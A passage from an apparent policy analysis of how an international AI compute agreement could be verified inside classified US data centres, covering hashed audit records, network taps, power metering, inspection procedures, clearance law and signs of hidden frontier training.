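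The operator can reduce the amount of data by combining the hashes. A computer hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This final hash covers every record. One combined hash an hour comes to 768 bytes a day.

| Report | Data released per day | Time to leak a 1-terabyte model | What the verifier learns at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash per chip per minute | 1.8 GB | 18 months | Which chips are reporting |
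| One combined hash per minute | 46 KB | 59,000 years | That the region is reporting |
| One combined hash per hour | 768 bytes | 3.6 million years | That the region is reporting |

The hourly hash still commits the operator, at a known time, to the contents of 2.4 million records, one per chip per minute. If the verifier later asks for one of them, the operator can supply it with 22 other hashes from the chain of pairs (about 700 bytes), and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered the record since that hour.

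An hourly hash cannot prove that the record was true when the operator made it, or that every chip in the building contributed a record. The verifier also wouldn't notice if 8,000 chips stopped reporting, though it would with separate hashes. And 768 bytes is still enough to give away 24 encryption keys, so the operator would have to keep checking what the device sent. An hourly hash is still the better choice for an intelligence site, because a forbidden training run takes weeks and the verifier would gain little from a report every minute.

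### Records sealed now and opened later

A combined hash is only useful if somebody checks the records behind it. The operator would keep the records in the building and send out the hashes. Later, the verifier would pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the original records that match them. Under Cankaya's rules, a missing or altered record counts as a failed inspection.

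The number of checks can be surprisingly small. To perform $10^{26}$ operations in a year, an agency would have to use 8,000 of the 40,000 chips, so about a fifth of its records would be false. The chance of picking at least one false record in 14 random checks is:

$$1 - 0.8^{14} \approx 96\%$$

Detecting much smaller violations takes more checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have the same 96% chance of finding at least one, however large the data centre. In the Secret building, 0.1% of the chips is 40, far too few for frontier training. These odds assume that a checker can always tell a false record from a true one, which is the difficult part.

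Storage should not be a serious obstacle. If the classified region handled 50 million prompts in five months, about the volume assumed for GenAI.mil, and its software added 200 bytes of formatting to every token, the records would take up about 20 terabytes.

Choosing when to open the records is harder. An agency would like to wait for years, until its questions no longer matter, but by then it could have trained a forbidden model and used it for most of that time. Cankaya argues that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. A long delay weakens this deterrent, because a state that has already gained a decisive advantage may not care much about being caught. The verifier should therefore be able to open at least a few records every month or two.

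Delay does make cheating harder, because false records have to fool every checking program invented before the records are opened. States could also begin sealing records before agreeing on how to examine them. For that reason, and because it releases so little information, this is the best of these designs to start with.

### Network taps

The records need to come from a source that keeps the operator from simply inventing them. One such source could be a network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trades, and Cankaya mentions a German exchange operator that installed 60 of them in Frankfurt.

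Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside. Unused parts of a network message can hide information, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers that the two sides generate together. It holds messages for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. It then sends the verifier only hashes of the contents, and the operator stores the originals.

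Air-gapped regions also have cables like these. Microsoft's Secret cloud, for example, connects to the military's SIPRNet network, and a gateway could sit at that connection. The design is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from getting out, which is a weaker guarantee than stopping the work. An agency could train a forbidden model behind the gateway and leave it there. But if analysts elsewhere queried it, its answers would pass through the gateway and would not match what the declared model would have produced.

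The comparison is imperfect because small rounding differences can make the same model give slightly different answers. An operator could use this variation to hide data in ordinary replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits per second for 200,000 chips running at full load. The Secret building has a fifth as many chips, so at that rate per chip the operator could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in about 12 days.

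The remedy is to log enough detail for someone to repeat each calculation exactly. A commenter on Cankaya's draft called that a re-engineering nightmare that would push serious work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that most software for running models already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them, and that distinction is probably right. A classified region that was only supposed to run models would therefore be much easier to check than one that also trained them.

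Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap between racks of servers misses traffic between chips in the same rack. Taps would work best alongside the cable limit from the narrow exemption, which divides the chips into groups of 128, each with a link of about 1 megabit per second. The Secret building would have 313 groups, which together could send at most 3.4 terabytes a day, so one large hard drive could hold about a week's traffic. The taps would also show whether the operator was keeping to the limit.

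Cankaya wants the whole monitoring system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At El Capitan's price per chip, those limits would be $54 million and $5.4 million for the Secret building. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their simulation so far handles 39 megabits per second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans up network messages at full speed, but not for a setting in which two governments distrust each other's chips.

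### Power sensors

A tap on a data centre's external cables can't record anything about a job that sends no data out. Power sensors could fill part of this gap. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the electricity a data centre uses, re-running samples of its declared work on trusted computers, and checking whether all the declared work accounts for the electricity measured.

Suppose the declared jobs in the Secret building should need 25 megawatts, but the meter shows an average of 40. The extra 15 megawatts could power about 15,000 H100-equivalents, enough for $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 90 days. The operator might reply that its software is inefficient, and the verifier would have no good way to disprove it. Baker and colleagues list, among other unsolved problems, predicting how efficiently a job should run and what its power use should look like. Classified jobs would be especially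 hard to predict because few outsiders have seen similar ones.

Sensors and simple network taps work with existing buildings and chips, although the strongest taps need redesigned hardware beside each chip. An agency would worry that detailed power readings would reveal when its analysts were busiest. Hourly totals would reduce that risk and still be good enough for checking the sums.

### A room that both sides trust

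A sealed record contains secret data, so inspectors need a way to check it without learning the secrets in it. Nuclear researchers have worked on a similar problem. Two American systems, CIVET and TRIS, analyse a warhead's radiation, which could reveal its design. CIVET shows inspectors only whether the object passed.

Cankaya proposes a small auditing room inside the monitored data centre, with its own air gap. It would hold at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each with parts from different suppliers. When the verifier challenged a hash, the operator would feed the original record to each computer. Each would check that the record matched the hash, then repeat the calculation to check that the declared model gave the recorded answer. A result would leave the room only if every computer produced it.

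Repeating a frontier model's work takes fast chips, which are too complicated for anyone to certify as trustworthy. Each side would therefore use a simple, carefully checked computer to supervise an ordinary AI server. The simple computer would give the server the question but withhold the operator's declared answer, so a compromised server could not fake a match. The equipment might fit in three racks, which would be far easier to guard than the whole data centre.

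The verifier's computer would still be handling intelligence material, so leaking even a few bits would matter. The computer could leak one bit by deliberately causing a fault, since everyone would notice the missing result. If the parties tolerated ten faults a year, a hostile verifier could get answers to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether analysts had been asking about a particular submarine. Cankaya would set a limit on faults and investigate anything above it, but does not say what the limit should be.

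False alarms are a problem for the verifier too. Cankaya's draft describes AI inspectors that would read records and judge whether a model's use breaks the rules. Several commenters expected so many false alarms that a cheat could hide among them. For a classified region, the room should be limited to narrower questions: whether the chips were running a model or training one, and whether that model was on the declared list. The computers would still have to process analysts' prompts, but nobody would have to interpret them.

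Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured clusters like this among the things states still need to build. Cankaya's version would also require people from both sides to inspect the optical parts and watch over the equipment, in a building that foreign inspectors currently have no right to enter.

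## Getting inspectors past clearance and classification law

Suppose an agreement is in force and the verifier asks to send six foreign inspectors into the Secret building on the example campus to count racks and look at the network cables. American law as of December 2026 would stop them. Most of the rules come from the executive branch, so a president could lift those without asking Congress. The rules also restrict access to classified information more than access to rooms. Chemical and nuclear treaties rely on this distinction by having the host cover or remove its secrets before letting the inspectors in.

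### The rules an inspector would meet, in order

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires anyone who sees classified information to have a clearance, a work reason and a signed nondisclosure agreement. ISOO (2026), the office that supervises the classification system, was still applying the order in August 2026. Even if an agency granted everything else, an inspector would struggle with the nondisclosure agreement, because an inspector's job is to report to somebody outside the American government.

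The order has a separate route for foreign governments, which it defines to include international organisations of governments. Agencies may give them classified information under a statute, at the President's direction, or with the consent of the originating agency. An emergency clause lets an agency head disclose it to people who are not eligible, but only to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, so a routine inspection would not qualify.

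Special access programmes, which protect unusually sensitive secrets, are even harder to inspect. An agency head may restrict ISOO's access to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone. It would be better to begin foreign inspections in halls that hold none of these programmes.

A hyperscaler with classified contracts must also follow Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under these rules, a contractor may disclose classified information to a foreign person only if the contract provides for it and the responsible authority agrees in writing. That authority is the Director of National Intelligence for compartmented intelligence, the National Security Agency for material that protects communications, and the Energy Department for nuclear weapons data. Letting foreign inspectors into a hall with several customers could therefore require several written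 agreements.

The same rule allows a non-citizen limited access if they have rare skills urgently needed for a particular government contract. This access never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, and an inspector is not working on the contract anyway.

For a classified visit, the inspector's embassy would send a request to the American government, which may approve it, deny it or decline to decide. Even if the government approves, the company must still agree to receive the visitor, so a hyperscaler could block an inspection that both governments wanted. The company must also keep the visitor from learning how much access the government has authorised. The agreement would have to override that provision, because inspectors cannot carry out an inspection under agreed limits without knowing the limits.

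Rules on foreign ownership, control or influence could apply to the company even if no inspector came. They apply when a foreign interest has the power to decide matters affecting a contractor's operations in a way that could expose secrets or harm a classified contract. The rules cover power held through ownership, contracts or "other means". A verifier that could order a hyperscaler to switch off chips might fit this description, and the company could lose its clearance unless it limited the verifier's influence. Drafters can avoid the problem by addressing every order to the American government, which would then instruct the company.

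ICD 705, the standard for secure rooms and buildings, applies if the hall holds compartmented intelligence, as Top Secret regions often do. People without the right clearance enter such rooms to repair the cooling, for example, but staff hide the intelligence before they arrive and escort them throughout. Inspectors could enter on the same terms. Their instruments would be a bigger problem than their presence, because security officers tightly control electronic devices in these rooms.

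Nuclear weapons data has the strongest protection. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the United States may share this data, known as Restricted Data, with another country only under a formal agreement for cooperation, which Congress reviews. A new AI verification body would have no such agreement, and a president could not simply order the data released to it. The practical answer is to keep Restricted Data out of any rented data hall that inspectors may visit.

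The Pentagon also applies two tests before giving military secrets to foreigners: whether access is in the interest of the United States, and whether the recipient can and will protect the information (Defense Security Cooperation University, 2024). The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) adds that the recipient's own government must vouch for each person, so China would have to assure the United States that Chinese inspectors would protect American secrets. The directive also requires officials to get approval before making an offer that could lead to disclosure, so American negotiators would need permission before proposing an inspection that might reveal military secrets.

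| Barrier | Who can lift it | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, nondisclosure agreement and need to know | The President, or the originating agency for a release to a foreign government | None |
| Industrial security rule | The agency responsible for the information, in writing; the company must also accept the visit | None |
| Foreign influence over the company | The agency that oversees the company's clearance, once the company limits the influence | None |
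| ICD 705 rooms | The Director of National Intelligence or the agency that approves the room | None |
| Military disclosure policy | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, or the national disclosure committee | None |
| Restricted Data | The Energy Department, under an agreement for cooperation | Reviews the agreement; must change the law if no agreement can cover the recipient |
| Search of private premises | The owner by consent, or a judge by warrant | Sets the warrant procedure |

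Congress has deliberately left most of this to the executive. The U.S. Code's *Procedures* (1996) directs the President to set the rules on access and lets the President make exceptions to the background checks it requires for government employees. A later president can forbid what an earlier one allowed, so other states would have good reason to insist on a statute.

### What the provider may not say

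A hyperscaler is in a worse legal position than an inspector because it can break the law by answering the inspector's question. Under the industrial security rule, a contractor may normally reveal that it has a classified contract, its general subject and its total value, unless the agency forbids it. Amazon declined to confirm its place on the CIA's cloud contract, so a verifier should expect some providers to be unable to name a customer or confirm that one exists.

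The provider also needs permission to pass one agency's secrets to another. If the Commerce Department were compiling the American declaration, Amazon could not tell it on its own initiative about a hall whose use the CIA had classified. If the omission led to a court case, the company would need permission to explain itself to the judge, and even to share the secret with lawyers it hired for the case.

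The White House order also allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. A provider might lawfully hand over its chip invoices, a floor plan and a power bill in separate years, then find that an agency had classified the three together.

The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law. If Congress wrote the agreement's training limits into American law, an agency could not classify a forbidden training run just to hide it. It could still argue, often correctly, that the run's records would expose an intelligence method.

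The solution is to relieve the provider of the duty to answer inspectors' questions about closed halls. The state would declare each closed hall "exempt government computing" without naming the customer, and an official with access to all the agencies' contracts would check the declaration. The provider would give the same scripted reply about every closed hall, including empty ones, so inspectors could infer nothing from it. The industrial security rule permits disclosures that a contract specifies and the agency authorises, so the Pentagon could put the script and the inspection terms into the cloud contracts it plans to award from 2027. Adding them later would require reopening every task order.

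### How earlier treaties got inspectors into secret sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for managed access. In a challenge inspection, the host state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a particular area. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

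The convention also gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country's point of entry. The host may then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the perimeter. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

The nuclear Additional Protocol usually requires 24 hours' notice, which can fall to two hours when inspectors are already at the site. A state may restrict access to protect commercial secrets and information useful to bomb-makers, but the restrictions must not stop the IAEA from getting credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. This is a good standard for an AI agreement to borrow, because whether a restriction is acceptable depends on what inspectors can still establish.

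In 1998 Congress passed a law to carry out the chemical convention, and in 2006 it passed one for the Additional Protocol. The convention exempts no site, but the 1998 act lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, so the text of a treaty alone doesn't show which inspections a country will allow. Congress could easily add the same provision to a law on data halls, and other parties would probably copy it.

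The Pentagon has prepared its sites for foreign inspectors since 1990 through the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program. The program's members have included the Energy Department, the CIA and the FBI, according to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1999). The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) assigns the lead role to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which trains teams to visit a site on request and work out what an inspector could learn there. The National Security Agency contributes computer security specialists, and contractors can also ask for help.

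These teams could prepare a data hall with little change to their mandate. DTRA's On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate also supplies the escorts when chemical inspectors visit declared American military sites. The number of customers would make the work difficult, because the 2009 instruction requires the teams to coordinate with every part of the department that funds a contract at a contractor's facility on any contact with that facility, and a cloud region may serve dozens. Those talks would have to finish long before any inspector gave notice.

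Inspectors have also learned a lot without going inside. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched what left its gate. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which looked identical from outside to the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads.

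*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the parties inspecting each other. In treaties with more than two parties, 47.4% relied on inspectors from an institution, and those institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

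They therefore recommend a new AI inspectorate that monitors continuously from a distance and sends people when something looks wrong. They would have anomalies in the data trigger inspections automatically, because states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful patron. This is sensible for commercial data centres, but an air-gapped hall produces little remote data, so inspectors would have to rely more on visits there and schedule them independently of any anomaly.

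### A procedure for one data hall

The following example visit uses invented numbers. The Secret building's 40,000 chips are all H100s, in 1,250 racks of 32. Under the narrow exemption's cable limit, four racks make a group of 128 chips, and only a slow link connects each of the 313 groups to the others. The inspectors want to know whether the racks match the declaration and whether anyone has joined the groups with fast cables.

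| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | The verifier gives the American authority 24 hours' notice, and the authority alerts the agency and the provider |
| Monday 09:00 to Tuesday 07:00 | Staff remove papers, switch off displays, and cover labels and communications equipment |
| Tuesday 08:00 | Six inspectors arrive and meet twelve cleared escorts; both sides select the instruments |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The inspectors walk the aisles and count the racks |
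| Tuesday 12:00 | Both sides draw 15 groups at random |
| Tuesday 13:00 to 18:00 | Two teams examine 60 racks and open 15 servers |
| Tuesday 18:00 to 20:00 | Both sides settle disputes, screen the notes and sign a report |

The agency would not let foreign electronics into the hall, and the inspectors would not trust equipment the agency had prepared. The host can therefore bring two identical copies of each instrument. The inspectors pick one to use and take the other home to dismantle. They need only simple instruments: a camera with a fixed close-up lens, a cable tester and a scale.

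Shrouds should cover whatever identifies a customer or a programme, as well as the encryption devices that link the hall to a secret network. The National Security Agency would never let an inspector open one of these devices. A size rule avoids the problem by letting anything too small to contain an AI server stay covered, much as inspectors at missile plants concentrated on containers large enough to hold a missile.

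For the draw, each side writes down a number from 0 to 312, and both reveal their numbers at once. The sum, minus 313 if it exceeds 312, is the number of the chosen group. Neither side can control the result without knowing the other's number. They repeat this until they have 15 different groups, and from then on nobody touches a rack unless both sides are watching.

At each rack, the inspectors spend five minutes counting the servers and tracing the cables. In each group, the operator also shuts down one server and slides it out so the inspectors can count its eight chips, which takes 20 minutes. Two teams working in parallel need five hours. The 15 servers that are shut down contain 120 chips, or 0.3% of the building's total, so the inspection barely interrupts the agency's work.

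An agency would need about 8,000 linked chips, or 63 groups, to perform $10^{26}$ operations in a year. If 63 of the 313 groups had forbidden cables, the chance of finding at least one of them in a draw of 15 would be:

$$1 - \frac{250}{313} \times \frac{249}{312} \times \cdots \times \frac{236}{299} \approx 97\%$$

If only 16 groups were altered, one visit would have about a 55% chance of finding at least one, and four visits a year would raise that to 96%. This lower chance of detection is acceptable because 16 groups hold 2,048 chips, which would take almost four years to perform $10^{26}$ operations.

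These figures assume that the cables are still in place when the inspectors arrive, but a technician could remove them before the visit and put them back afterward. On their first visit, the inspectors should therefore put numbered seals on the unused network ports and on the ducts between groups. On later visits, they would check the seals at the selected groups and could detect tampering even if it had happened months earlier.

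The visit would also reveal roughly how many chips the building holds. An agency that had declared only a cap might object and could restrict the inspectors to the cables and seals, leaving them unable to tell whether it had installed faster chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests confidential hardware inventories modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA, but rates them as hard to achieve at present because no body has the power to demand them. If a body had that power, the inspectors could check the 15 open servers against such a list inside the hall and leave the list there.

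Disputes are most likely over places the escorts refuse to open. Suppose the inspectors find a locked cage with space for 20 racks. The host could first offer a substitute, such as letting one inspector look in from the doorway or measuring the cage's power supply. If that failed, both sides would seal the cage and the inspectors would return within three days. If the host still refused, the inspectors would count the cage as full in their report, adding 640 chips to the building's total. An honest agency could accept that for one cage, but an agency hiding thousands of chips would soon exceed its cap.

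The Code of Federal Regulations bars foreign visitors from taking custody of classified material, so the inspectors' notes also need a rule. An American officer would read the notes before they left the building and could black out passages. The original would stay in the building in a bag sealed by both sides, so that an arbitrator could later judge whether the officer had blacked out classified information or evidence of a violation.

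### What an inspector can see of a training run

Managed access works well for chemicals because the evidence is physical and specific. An instrument can detect sarin without recording anything else in the factory. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and can find particles of enriched uranium years after someone handled it. The host can therefore hide a great deal and inspectors can still run a convincing test.

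A training run leaves a file of weights and some logs, which the operator can delete or carry away on a drive, and the chips look the same afterwards. An inspector who visited during a forbidden run would see the same racks, lights and fans as on any other day. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms control rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

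An inspection can still establish what a hall is able to do. Inspectors can see fast cables between groups of chips, new servers and larger power supplies. If the agreement bans the equipment that a frontier training run requires, they can look for that equipment and don't need to recognise the run itself. This is a strong reason to prefer the cable limit to a bare promise not to train. In a hall with 40,000 fully connected chips, inspectors on the same twelve-hour visit could confirm the number of chips but, without monitoring devices, would learn almost nothing about their use.

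The cable limit also makes staffing easier. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would have to compete for those engineers if it judged training code, but it can hire data centre technicians to count servers and follow cables. It would still have to revise its procedures often, since new generations of chips may use different racks and wiring.

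### Searches of private premises

A hyperscaler's building is private property even when every customer inside is a government agency. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as people from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business whose owner refused them. It also held that they could get one without evidence of a violation if they showed that they had chosen the site under a neutral plan.

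The American rules for chemical inspections follow this pattern. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant of the kind the court described. For a challenge inspection, the Senate insisted on a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. A random schedule of visits to data halls should meet the easier administrative standard, because few plans could be more neutral.

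A visit prompted by suspicion would be harder, because the accusing state might have learned of a hidden cluster from a spy or an intercepted message and would be reluctant to show that evidence to an American judge. Drafters could reduce the problem by making most visits random and giving every declared hall a fair chance of selection.

The Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it noted that it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. It is unlikely to add AI data centres soon. Consent is a better way to avoid needing a warrant. The government could require every company that sells it classified computing to accept inspections in the contract, and few hyperscalers would give up that business to keep out a six-person team. The warrant procedure would still be needed for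 companies without such contracts.

Companies will also worry about their own secrets, such as the layout of a custom chip. The 1998 chemical weapons law lets companies seek compensation from the United States if they lose confidential business information through an inspection. A similar right for data halls might be expensive because the secrets are so valuable, but it would give the government a reason to train its escorts well.

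### American inspectors with foreign observers

An intelligence agency would probably counter by proposing that cleared American inspectors go in while foreign observers wait outside. Much of the legal basis for this exists. The industrial security rule already allows entry to US officials who come as inspectors and show their credentials, and ISOO can review on site how agencies protect classified information. The observers would draw the groups, hand over numbered seals and receive a one-page result. Most of the barriers in the table would no longer apply, because no foreigner would enter the hall.

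The obvious weakness is that the other side must believe the Americans. An inspector who found a violation would hold classified information, and could go to prison for telling the observers without permission. The government would have to authorise in advance the release of every possible result, including "fail". Even then, a career official might hesitate to report a failure.

Reciprocity is a more serious objection. If the United States can use its own inspectors to clear its halls, China can do the same, and Washington would have to accept their word. Past treaties are also discouraging, because states in two-party agreements have nearly always wanted to send their own people to inspect the other side. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral institution are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

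One visit can combine the two approaches. Foreign inspectors would walk the shrouded aisles, choose the groups, and check the cables and seals themselves. Cleared Americans would open the servers and any covered equipment while the foreigners watched from a few metres away. In a Top Secret hall, the agency might at first admit foreigners only to the outer corridor, where they could examine the power supply and the cables entering the room. This inspection would be weak, but it would give the escorts practice and let the agency find out how little visitors learn there.

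## Detecting frontier training that moves into classified facilities

A developer with monitored commercial data centres could train its next model in a classified region, where inspectors might be allowed to count racks but not to read logs. A government could ask for this, or pay for the run and keep the model. Either arrangement would defeat the agreement without anyone building a hidden data centre. Agencies also have ordinary reasons to work on AI models in classified regions, so a verifier has to know which kinds of work matter.

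### Running, fine-tuning, training from scratch and bringing models back

Most classified AI work probably consists of running a finished commercial model. Running a model does not change its weights, so a verifier who monitored the original training has little reason to worry about it. But the model may not be on a list of released products. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, was not yet public when Breaking Defense (2026) noted the NSA's reported use of it.

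An agency can also fine-tune the model on its own secrets. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, the agency has 10 billion tokens of intelligence reports, and training takes six operations per weight per token:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{10} = 6 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. But a long reinforcement learning run also adjusts a finished model, and it could take thousands of times as much computing. An agreement that allowed "fine-tuning" without a limit on operations would allow both.

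Training from scratch inside an enclave would produce a frontier model that no verifier had seen at any stage. There is no public evidence that any government has done this.

Finally, a developer could bring the results back to commercial use as a file of weights, as text the model had written, or as methods its engineers remembered. A company gains little from hidden training unless it brings the results out, because it cannot serve the public from an air-gapped building. But security officers would be very unlikely to release the weights of a model trained on classified data, because the model may repeat secrets. To get the weights out, the developer would have to train on unclassified data, and then its only good reason to use a classified building would be protection against theft.

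### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where AI companies could train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would go into an accredited data centre along with the data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants.

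The plan is to make military versions of existing models, which means fine-tuning them. It follows the pattern of the developers' 2025 contracts, under which they built prototypes. The Intercept describes those prototypes as the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

The Decoder presents the plan as a break with the past, because until then models could be used to process classified data but not trained on it. But such training was already technically possible, because customers of Microsoft's Top Secret cloud could fine-tune OpenAI's models. It is not publicly known whether any agency did so.

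The department intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, and see how well the models did. No one seems to have publicly announced since then that training on classified data has begun. In September, Vincent described the models on GenAI.mil as government-tuned, but that site handles only unclassified work.

Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out that if everyone in the department uses the same model, staff may get answers based on intelligence they aren't cleared to see. The obvious fix is to train a separate version for each group of cleared users. A verifier should therefore expect small training jobs to produce most of the many fine-tuned copies, each of which will have its own fingerprint.

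### What the Secret building could train, and how fast

At 40% utilisation, the 40,000 chips in the example campus's Secret building would take about 72 days to complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations. The table compares this with other jobs. The last column assumes the cable limit from the narrow exemption, which confines each job to a group of 128 chips.

| Job | Operations | All 40,000 chips | One group of 128 chips |
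|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | $6 \times 10^{21}$ | 6 minutes | 33 hours |
| Large reinforcement learning run | $10^{25}$ | 7 days | 6 years |
| New frontier model | $10^{26}$ | 72 days | 62 years |
| Larger frontier model | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | 217 days | 186 years |

A real project would take longer than 72 days, since developers also run trials, restart after failures and do post-training. That would give a verifier more time to notice. But a developer could do the trials openly in its commercial halls and move only the final run into a classified facility.

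It could move even less than that. Suppose the agreement's threshold is $10^{26}$ operations. The developer trains a model to $9 \times 10^{25}$ in a monitored hall, which is lawful, and declares the run finished. It then carries the weights into the Secret building and spends a week training the model past the threshold. An inspector who visited every two months would probably miss that week. A verifier should therefore ask what happened to any model whose declared run stopped just short of the threshold, and should treat a copy that enters an enclave as unfinished until the developer shows otherwise.

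### Reasons to move and reasons to stay

The main attraction of moving training into a classified facility is the exemption from monitoring. Security is another, more legitimate reason. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the American developers' work on breaking encryption. The developers are responsible for their own security. Anthropic has already delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). A company in that position could sincerely want an air-gapped building with armed guards.

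Government demand is strong, but most of the evidence concerns adapted copies of existing models. In February, Emil Michael told technology executives that the military wanted frontier models on networks at every classification level, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. Another example is the disputed request for an OpenAI model that rarely refused. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document containing the request was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Whether or not it was the signed contract, a developer could meet such a request by fine-tuning a model it already had.

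The shortage of cleared staff makes it harder to move frontier training into classified facilities. Frontier developers employ researchers from many countries, and experts told Reuters that a clearance rule would probably shut foreign staff out of research, including work they had written themselves (summarised in Wheatley 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). The experts were discussing cryptography, but a training run in a Secret region would exclude the same people.

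Government systems are also slow to work on. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other software to the models. This is one person's impression of office work on an unclassified site, but such delays would hinder engineers who adjust a training run many times a day more than they hinder office workers, and air-gapped networks are unlikely to be more convenient.

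Training data would be fairly easy to move into a classified facility. A run of $10^{26}$ operations could train a model with 500 billion weights on about 33 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 130 terabytes of text, which fits on six large hard drives. Reinforcement learning would be harder to move, because many of its tasks need live websites or commercial software that are unavailable behind the air gap.

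At the illustrative price of $3 an hour, renting 40,000 chips for 72 days would also cost about $208 million, slightly more than the maximum value of each developer's July 2025 Pentagon award. A government could easily afford that. A company would lose more from being unable to take the model out of the classified facility and serve other customers with it.

On this evidence, a company acting alone has little reason to move training into a classified facility unless it expects to get the model out. A government has much more reason to do so, because it can pay for the chips, get the engineers security clearances and use the finished model inside the facility. The verifier should focus mainly on governments and on the places where a company would have to bring a model back out.

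### Signs of hidden training and their innocent explanations

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger checks, such as chip features, network taps and interviews. The signs below are also supplements. They can justify an inspection or a question, but none of them proves a violation.

| Sign | Why it suggests training | Innocent explanation | Useful next step |
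|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip orders for an enclave | Running models for staff needs far fewer chips | Spare capacity for a war, or agents that use much more computing than chat | Ask for orders of fast network switches |
| High, steady power use for weeks | A training run uses its chips day and night | Weapons simulation, or bulk processing of intercepted messages | Compare monthly meter readings |
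| Training engineers moving to cleared posts | Somebody has to run the job | Installing and supporting models for the military | Interview those who stayed behind |
| A commercial model with no declared training run | It must have come from somewhere | Further work on an older model, or a run below the threshold | Ask the developer for the training records |

Chip orders are better evidence of an agency's plans when they include networking equipment. Answering queries requires fast links only within small groups of chips, while a frontier training run requires them across thousands. An order for enough switches to connect all 40,000 chips would therefore be stronger evidence of training than an order for the chips alone. But Microsoft already offers thousands of linked chips in its classified clouds, so such an order would also have a commercial explanation.

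Monthly power readings can reveal a training run that an annual total could hide. Suppose the Secret building normally draws 20 megawatts and so uses about 175 gigawatt-hours a year. A 72-day run at the full 40 megawatts would add 35 gigawatt-hours. That would raise the annual total by a fifth, which a busy year could also explain, but it would double the reading for a full month of training.

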